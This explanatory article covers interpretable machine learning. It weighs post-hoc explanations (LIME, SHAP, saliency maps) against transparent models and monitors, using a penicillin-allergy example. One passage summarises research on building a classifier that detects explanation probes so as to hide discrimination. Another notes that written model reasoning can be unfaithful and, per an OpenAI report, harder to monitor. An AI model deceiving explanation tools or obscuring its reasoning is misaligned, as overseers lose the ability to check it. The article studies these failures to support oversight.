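# Interpretability by construction: readable AI models and readable models of expected AI behaviour

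## What does it mean to build an AI system so that it can be understood?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Many AI systems in everyday use are barely interpretable. A large neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call such a system a black box because anyone can see its inputs and outputs, but nobody can follow how it gets from one to the other.

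Interpretability by construction means putting something readable in place before the system runs. Designers can build the system itself from parts that a person can read, or they can leave it opaque and write a separate, readable model of how it should behave. A program then checks the system's behaviour against that model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that "interpretability" had "no formal technical meaning", and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined.

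### A recommendation of penicillin

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a fever and a bad cough. A black-box system reads the patient's record, which lists a penicillin allergy, and recommends penicillin.

Onnes (2022) describes the general problem in *Monitoring AI systems*. Developers train a treatment-recommendation system on data from several hospitals so that it performs well overall. A hospital with its own protocols then uses the system, and good average performance doesn't show whether a given recommendation is acceptable there.

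Errors of this kind happen. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark of medication choices by language models (AI systems that produce text), found 137 cases in which one of two Google models chose a drug listed in the patient's allergy field. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided every such drug in 117 of those cases. So the models probably had the necessary pharmacological knowledge, but the allergy appeared early in a long prompt and had no effect on the answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 language models and found that mean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1% on questions where a changed fact about the patient altered whether a safety rule applied. Those models did well when a patient attribute directly signalled a familiar danger, as an allergy does, but struggled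 when the facts should have narrowed or lifted a warning.

The hospital can ask for an explanation of the penicillin recommendation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards, for instance by slightly altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. It might report that the fever and the cough counted most. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out that such methods describe how a model behaved, not how it works internally, and that many rely on simplified models that hold only for a limited range of cases. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system produced the output, and whether post-hoc explanations are faithful is disputed. A model's own commentary isn't a safe substitute either. In the medication-safety test, the written rationales often mentioned the changed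 fact, but the final answer stayed the same.

Alternatively, the hospital can replace the black box with a transparent model, whose working parts a person can read and follow. Medicine already has some of these models. *PEN-DEL*, a report on a hospital project to remove mistaken allergy labels, describes PEN-FAST, a validated scoring system that sorts adults by the risk that a penicillin allergy test would come out positive. A doctor can add up the score by hand. But a short score covers only one narrow question, and it cannot process a chart full of free text. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree", which is a model made up of a branching series of simple questions.

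The remaining option is to keep the black box and check it. The hospital writes its expectations into a reference model, an explicit and readable model of how the system should behave, and compares each recommendation with it. *Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model for Automatic Pediatric Dental Record Understanding* (2025) contains a simple version. A language model proposes an antibiotic, and a formula then scores the proposal:

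safety = w₁ × (dose score) + w₂ × (allergy score) + w₃ × (interaction score)

If the total falls below a threshold, the program rejects the drug and the model has to propose another. Because the formula is visible, a reader can find flaws in it without looking inside the language model. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal. A drug that scores 1 on dose and interactions but 0 on allergy then gets a total of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.6 would let it through. Whoever sets the weights has to prevent this.

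Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, used written rules to check antibiotic choices for 493 real admissions at a hospital in Bucharest. The rules stated when the severity of an illness or the risk of resistant bacteria justified certain broad-spectrum antibiotics, but did not cover allergies. The language model's choices broke a rule in 4.9% of admissions and the doctors' choices in 17.0%. The comparison was retrospective and measured only agreement with the rules, and no patient received the model's treatment. The researchers decline to infer that the model gave better care, and they note that doctors facing a severe infection can have sound reasons to prescribe broadly.

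### Two senses of "glass box"

People use the phrase "glass box" both for a transparent model and for a readable check on an opaque one, which causes some confusion.

In the older and more obvious sense, the glass box is the model itself. The PEN-FAST score is a glass box because the calculation a reader inspects is the same one that produces the result. Leonelli's "glassbox" roughly fits this sense too, since it uses a readable probabilistic model for the reasoning and language models for the reading and writing.

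In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) instead put the glass box around a system, which may itself stay entirely opaque. The people responsible start from a value, such as privacy, and translate it into more and more concrete norms until they reach requirements on inputs and outputs alone. In the paper's example of a system that advises on mortgages, customers might agree that using only the personal data already available to the tax agency respects privacy. The matching requirement is that nobody enters any other kind of data. A monitor, the procedure that compares behaviour with the reference model while the system runs, can then test for this without access to the system's internals, so the same glass box works for a neural network or a hand-written program.

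Some norms are harder to check than others. Checking a rule about a single applicant requires only that applicant's case, whereas checking that similar applicants receive the same treatment requires records of many. Aler Tubella and colleagues also warn that a roughly drawn box may forbid acceptable behaviour, while a very specific one may leave the system no room to adapt.

Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, carried this second idea over to the hospital. Their box is a probabilistic model of local protocols and patient-specific facts. It is a normative model, meaning that it sets out how a system ought to behave in a given context, where a descriptive model records how it usually behaves. (*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, draws the same line between what a system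 naturally does and what people want from it.)

With a transparent model, the doctor could trace the penicillin recommendation and discover, for example, that the patient's allergy carried no weight in the sum. With a glass box around a black box, the doctor would learn that penicillin is unacceptable for this patient under the hospital's rules, and which rule it would break, but not why the black box chose it.

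### Levels of transparency

Lipton divides transparency into three properties.

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers that training has set) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
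- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. People understand how it behaves and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these as nested, so that a simulatable model also has the other two properties. Lipton's definitions do not strictly require this, since a person could work through a five-term formula by hand even if its inputs had no names and an obscure search procedure had produced it.

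A linear model shows how the properties come apart. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

If a linear model has five terms, such as temperature, age and three test results, a doctor can compute its score with five multiplications and five additions, so the model is simulatable. It is also decomposable, because each weight is the amount the score changes when its input rises by one unit. If its makers fit it by least squares, which minimises the total squared error, the mathematics of the training is also well understood.

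At ten seconds a term, a model with 5,000 terms would take nearly fourteen hours to work through for one patient, so it is no longer simulatable in practice. It is still decomposable as long as every input means something to a reader. It is also still algorithmically transparent, provided that least squares has a unique solution, which requires at least as many records as weights and no input that is a linear combination of the others. This condition hardly matters for the small model, but a hospital with 3,000 patient records cannot determine 5,000 weights uniquely without adding a constraint.

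Weld (2018) would judge the large model more favourably. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* argues that the better criterion is whether a user can predict how a change to an input will change the output. Weld's example is a model that rates the mood of a text by adding up evidence from thousands of words. Nobody could run it by hand, but a word's weight shows how the rating would change if the word were missing. Anyone who can simulate a model can answer such questions, but the reverse does not hold, so Weld's test is easier to pass. It may also be more useful for the penicillin patient, because the doctor mainly wants to know whether the allergy made a difference, and in a linear model just one of the 5,000 weights shows that.

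A weight accurately shows how the model uses an input, but it is poor evidence of that input's effect in the world. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree twelve questions deep can have 4,096 end points, but any one patient passes through only twelve questions, so a single decision is easy to follow even when the whole tree is not. How much time is "reasonable" is also a matter of judgement. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no set protocol exists for measuring simulatability. Its own survey counted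 how many multiple-choice questions about a formula's output people answered correctly.

### A Bayesian network for the penicillin patient

Hospital rules have exceptions, and a reference model that could only say "always" or "never" would often be wrong. This is the main reason for using probabilities, and in particular conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the share of B cases in which A also holds:

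Pr(A given B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B)

If 400 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and 326 of those 400 get a penicillin recommendation, the probability of the recommendation given infection is 326/400, or 0.815.

A Bayesian network organises many such numbers. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, define it as a graph plus a set of local distributions. The graph has one node for each variable, with arrows between them that never lead round in a circle. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Graph and tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of values. (For an AI agent that takes many steps in a row, researchers can use a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next.)

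Here is a small network with invented numbers. I stands for a bacterial infection, C for a penicillin allergy in the chart, and O for a recommendation of penicillin in line with the hospital's practice. Arrows run from I to O and from C to O. I and C are independent, so neither changes the probability of the other. Pr(I) is 0.4 and Pr(C) is 0.1. The table for O has four rows:

| Infection (I) | Allergy (C) | Probability of O |
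|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | 0.05 |
| no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.01 |

The figures are made up, but two of them resemble real ones. The *Executive Summary* of a review of antibiotic allergy reports that up to 11.5% of adults in high-income countries say they are allergic to penicillin, and that more than 90% of antibiotic allergy labels are inaccurate. Some patients with a label can therefore take the drug safely, which is why the table gives 0.05 rather than zero. *Point prevalence survey of antibiotic allergies in hospitalized patients* reports that 40% of patients with a penicillin allergy label had received penicillin since their first reaction, some of them inadvertently.

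The probability of any full combination is the product of the matching entries. For an infected patient with no allergy who gets a recommendation of penicillin, that is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The network needs six numbers in all, each of which a doctor can question separately, and it easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability. Larger networks may fail it, because each further yes-or-no parent doubles the table for O, and ten parents would give it 1,024 rows.

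The probability of O in each allergy context is its weighted average over infected and uninfected patients. Because I and C are independent, the share of infected patients is 0.4 in both contexts.

- Without an allergy: Pr(O) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.
- With an allergy: Pr(O) = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.026.

The allergy is what Onnes and colleagues call a context variable, a fact that the reference model includes but the AI system does not take into account. A system that takes the infection into account but ignores the allergy in effect averages over patients with and without the allergy. The probability of recommending penicillin is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, which makes it look like an ordinary choice for an infected patient. For an infected patient with the allergy in the chart, the hospital's figure is 0.05, about sixteen times lower.

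## Why not explain a black box after the fact?

A hospital could skip writing a reference model if it could get a trustworthy explanation of each recommendation. The two most popular tools for this, LIME and SHAP, score each input's contribution to a single output. Both require only the ability to run the system on new inputs, with no knowledge of its internals.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood. For the penicillin patient, the procedure would go like this:

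1. A program makes many altered copies of the patient's record. It adds random noise to the numbers, or removes words if the record is text.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and notes the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real record.
4. It fits a short linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

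In symbols, the program looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, x′ runs over the altered copies, π(x′) is the closeness of a copy to the original, and Ω(g) counts the inputs that g uses. The first part penalises disagreement with the black box and the second penalises length. Somebody has to decide how many copies to make and what "close" means, and a second run with different random copies can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

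*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout. It credits each input with its average contribution over all combinations of the other inputs.

Suppose a black box scores penicillin at 0.1 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 0.4 with a fever alone, 0.3 with a cough alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the fever first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it after the cough raises the score by 0.6, so the fever's share is the average, 0.45. The cough adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after the fever, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. If the black box doesn't use the allergy, adding the allergy never changes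 the score, so its share is zero.

As *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains, the Shapley value is the only division of this additive kind with three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input that matters more in one model than in another gets a larger share there. But the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because twenty inputs have more than a million combinations. The general-purpose approximation assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Most models also can't run with an input left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background set of other cases, which somebody has to choose.

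### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should depend on such tools for decisions like bail or medical treatment. Set out premise by premise, the argument is roughly this:

1. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be equal to the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any other explanation is therefore wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
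3. People who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot rely on it, or on the black box that it explains.
4. High-stakes decisions need models that people can rely on.

Rudin concludes that developers should build interpretable models for these decisions, and adds that doing so does not have to reduce accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives a reason for the fourth premise. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. But in a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

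An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produced them, which complicates the first two premises. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a linear model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

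The 10% of cases where the outputs differ may be the lesser problem, because anyone can find them by running both models and then discard the explanation. When the outputs match, the user still doesn't know whether the models reached them for the same reason. Rudin suggests calling these explanations "summaries of predictions", which seems an accurate description of what LIME and SHAP calculate.

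### Tests of post-hoc explanations

Rudin's argument doesn't establish how badly explanations go wrong in practice. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can largely control them. The altered records that LIME and SHAP create tend to look unlike real ones, so a second program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues trained such a detector and built a two-faced classifier around it:

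e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f decides by race or gender alone, and ψ decides by a harmless feature. Real people get f's decisions, while the explanation tool mostly receives ψ's. The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They counted an attack as successful when the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation.

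| Dataset | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Real cases still decided as f would (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, the attack changed the LIME coefficient for race from −0.42 to zero, and the 0.42 moved to the harmless feature. The attack on LIME did not change any real decisions. In the attack on SHAP, the detector mistook up to a quarter of real people for altered records, so they escaped the discriminatory rule. The attack on SHAP was also less effective when ψ used two harmless features instead of one, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases. Both attacks require a developer who sets out to deceive, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary models get misleading explanations.

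*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations that nobody had designed to deceive. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. If the map reflects what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps from two methods, the plain gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each pixel) and GradCAM, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however many layers the researchers randomized. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized,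 although the positive and negative signs were jumbled by then.

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has not learned what a digit looks like, yet its Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero highlighted most of the zero and could easily have convinced a viewer. An edge detector makes very similar pictures without any training or classifier. Rudin gives a related example, where the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

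However, the evidence against Guided Backpropagation is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these tests depend on the images used. On specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The earlier failures may therefore be partly due to test images in which a single object fills the frame. The warning against judging a map by its looks still holds, because in ordinary use nobody knows what the correct map would be.

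Different methods can also contradict one another about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools, and 21 of them had often run into this. One recalled a refused loan where the first method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and the second counted it against. To measure the problem, the researchers compared six methods on tables, text and images. Their simplest measure is the overlap between two lists of the k most important features:

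feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) / k

Stricter measures also require a feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. On the COMPAS data, methods scored somewhat better on feature agreement than on most other measures, but the feature agreement score could not fall below 0.6. The data have only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two sets of five share at least three. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that rank single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

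The methods measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong. But a data scientist still needs a reason to choose one method over another, and few seem to have one. In 86% of responses to Krishna and colleagues' online study, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would spare people the choice, but two methods can give the same false explanation.

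Some problems with explaining a model after the fact come from the data, so a better method won't remove them. Suppose two blood tests carry almost the same information. Two equally accurate models may then rely on different tests. If a hospital retrains its system and the new model relies on the other test, a faithful ranking of the tests by importance has to change too. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of the models. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two tests unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features correlate, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

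### A mathematical limit on SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that is directly relevant to a question a doctor is likely to ask, whether the output would change if some fact about the patient changed. The result applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over the method's comparison data, called the baseline. *Linearity* means that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

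Completeness can make a score misleading, as an invented example shows. A model rates the dose of a drug. Its rating climbs steadily from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 5, then falls steadily back to 0 at a dose of 10, so doses of 3 and 7 both get 0.6. With no dose as the baseline, completeness forces the score for "dose" to be +0.6 in both cases. But a slightly larger dose would raise the rating at 3 and lower it at 7, so someone who reads the positive score as "more would be better" would be wrong at 7.

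Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for a sufficiently flexible class of models this can always happen. Pick any two kinds of behaviour near a given input, such as rising and falling. There are models that behave in each way and receive the same score. It follows that for any test based on the score alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both refer to the worst case among the models. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, and by the theorem, the test's total cannot be higher. The theorem applies to ordinary neural networks because they are flexible enough, but not to linear models, which SHAP describes correctly.

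A worst case might be rare, so the paper also looks at averages. In a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. The paper then uses ten neural networks trained on each of eight standard datasets to test how well each method predicts whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

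Researchers have relied on the kind of inference this result undermines. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. To find out whether moving one feature by up to δ can shift the output by at least ε, run the model n times at random points in that range. The probability of detecting a shift is

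1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 0.92. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs for a similar result, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The task is much easier for the penicillin patient because the allergy field has only two values, so a doctor can switch it and see whether the recommendation changes.

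### Opposed interests

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant may want to contest the decision, and the bank would like it to stand. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations are then of little use to the applicant, even if the bank doesn't use a trick like Slack and colleagues' detector. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. All of these choices may be defensible, so the bank can pick a combination that favours it and nobody can prove that it did anything wrong.

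Someone explaining a black box's decision after the fact can choose from many explanations. One popular kind, the counterfactual, describes a change that would have reversed the decision ("with €10,000 more income you would have received the loan"). In a standard set of German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they switched to another type of model that made the same decision, fewer than half of the counterfactuals still reversed it. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier after training on random labels.

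Even to check that the bank's explanations have anything to do with its decisions, a regulator must be able to run the bank's system on cases the regulator chooses. With that access, the regulator can test directly whether the system treats men and women differently, so the explanations become redundant. I find no obvious gap in this step, but the regulator must still decide what to test, and Bordt and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much such testing can establish.

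Medicine falls between the two situations. The maker of a diagnostic system and the doctors who use it mostly want the same thing, but once penicillin has harmed an allergic patient, the patient and the maker want different things.

### What can be said for explanations

Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations help when everyone involved wants to find the truth, as in debugging and scientific discovery. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known case in which a classifier sorted online posts into "Christian" and "atheism" with 92.4% accuracy. LIME removed words one at a time and revealed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not help with real documents. A developer can check a hint like this, so following it up may save the project and at worst wastes some time. A defendant or patient who is given an explanation usually can't check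 it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues defend the use of approximations, which are common in science. Engineers can rely on Newton's physics, even though it fails at very large and very small scales, because they know where it fails. By this standard, Rudin's second premise rules out too much, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time can still be usable if its errors fall in a known region. But Mittelstadt and colleagues also observe that researchers on explanation generally avoid testing their approximations and mapping where they fail. Until they do, a doctor using a LIME explanation lacks the engineer's knowledge of when the approximation can be trusted.

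Mechanistic interpretability is a different kind of reply. Researchers in this field study the numbers inside a neural network and try to work out what calculation the network performs. They can test an idea by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Rudin's first premise concerns a second model that imitates the first, but these researchers study the original network directly. A complete and readable account of its calculation would make the network transparent, as Rudin wants, rather than redundant.

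The second premise still applies to partial accounts, which may omit whatever mattered in a particular case. A method with access to the network's internals can also give unfaithful explanations. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network's own layers, yet its maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

### Written reasoning

A language model can explain its own answer by writing out its reasoning first. This text is another output of the same network, and it may omit or misstate what determined the answer, even if it reads like a record of how the model got there. The mismatched rationales in the medication-safety test suggest that this can happen.

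Written reasoning does differ from a LIME explanation, which is produced after the answer, in that it can affect the answer. The model produces each new word partly on the basis of the words it has already written. Researchers can test how much the reasoning affects the answer by altering or deleting a step and checking whether the answer changes.

Written reasoning that is informative now may not remain so. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A hospital that relied on reading a model's reasoning could therefore lose that safeguard when it upgraded the model. A check on the recommendation itself, such as whether it conflicts with the allergy in the chart, would still work.

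## How are readable predictors built, and do they cost accuracy?

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions only helps if such models exist and predict well. They exist for data in tables, such as one with a row for each patient and a column for each fact. The common kinds are additive models, short sets of rules, and scores that a person can add up by hand. How much accuracy they lose is more contested.

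### Additive models

A linear model has one weight per input, so a rise in temperature from 37 to 38 °C counts exactly as much as a rise from 40 to 41 °C. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of features, and a reader can look at each pair as a heat map. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome this scale is the log-odds, and a total score s corresponds to the probability

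p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted a model of this kind to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. About one in ten had died, which corresponds to a starting score of about −2.2. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If a patient has both and nothing else changes the score, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of 30%. A doctor can check each of these contributions on its curve.

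The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular program for learning the curves. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first version. It trains in rounds, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes:

1. The program starts with flat curves, so it predicts the average for everyone, and records its error for each patient.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to those errors, using a single feature such as age.
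3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve and recalculates the errors.
4. It repeats this for every other feature, then returns to age and starts the next round.

Suppose the model predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and the average is six days. The third of patients who are over 65 stay two days longer than average, and the rest stay one day less. The first age tree splits the patients at 65 and returns +2 and −1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the program adds only +0.02 and −0.01 to the age curve before moving to the next feature. These small steps matter when features overlap. If age and the number of other illnesses both predict a long stay, a program that took full steps would attribute most of their shared effect to whichever feature came first. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds at this rate for the best results.

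Because each tree uses one feature, all the trees for a feature such as age add up to a single stepped curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter in combination and adds the strongest pairs. Training on many random samples of the data makes the curves smoother and gives them error bars, according to *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023). Ordinary boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, also fit each new tree to the remaining errors, but each tree can combine many features, so nobody can draw the result as a set of curves.

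A curve can be easy to read and still mislead. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an expert may find no justification for what an EBM has learned, and *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that equally accurate additive models can have visibly different curves. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the records used zero for any rate that was normal or unmeasured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The heart-rate curve still covers this range, and readers would know to ignore that part only if they checked how many patients it was based on.

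### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

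Caruana and colleagues report that a less accurate system that learned readable rules had concluded that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

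The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing the asthma field and retraining, but they had no way of knowing what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment, and the networks rated them as low-risk too. The project therefore used logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

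Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their additive model, which had 56 terms. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The first project had missed both patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains these patterns too, and recommend checking this before changing the terms.

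A doctor who redraws the curve, however, has to supply the number, because few asthmatic patients received ordinary care and the records can't show how they would have fared with it. Whether the model needs an edit depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen under the care patients usually get.

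Deleting a term may also leave part of its effect behind in related features. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained models to recognise which of 442,067 American survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. With one threshold for everyone, the EBM's detection rate was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and the rest came through other features. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced it to 1.0. But XGBoost, a black box, reached 1.1 using only separate thresholds for men and women. Narrowing the gap this far therefore didn't require a readable model, although the EBM's terms showed that sex affected its predictions partly through combinations with age, general health and smoking.

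Bad terms are also harder to find in larger models. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each affects a given patient's predicted risk, since usually fewer than a hundred are relevant. This makes each prediction readable, but a harmful term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed until the model assesses one of them.

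### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. A short list is simulatable in Lipton's sense, while an EBM with dozens of curves is only decomposable. Ordinary programs build trees greedily. They choose the best first question, then the best second question given the first, and so on, so they can miss a better tree that starts with a weaker question. Two newer programs, CORELS for rule lists and GOSDT for trees, search for the best solution and prove they have found it.

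To do this they need an exact definition of "best". *Fairwashing* (2019) gives the quantity that CORELS minimises:

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The penalty λ sets how much an extra rule must improve accuracy to be worth including. With λ = 0.01, the rule must correct more than one case in a hundred.

Checking every list would take far too long. With 100 possible conditions, there are about nine billion ways to choose and order five of them. CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top down, and for each beginning it calculates the lowest value of R that any continuation could reach.

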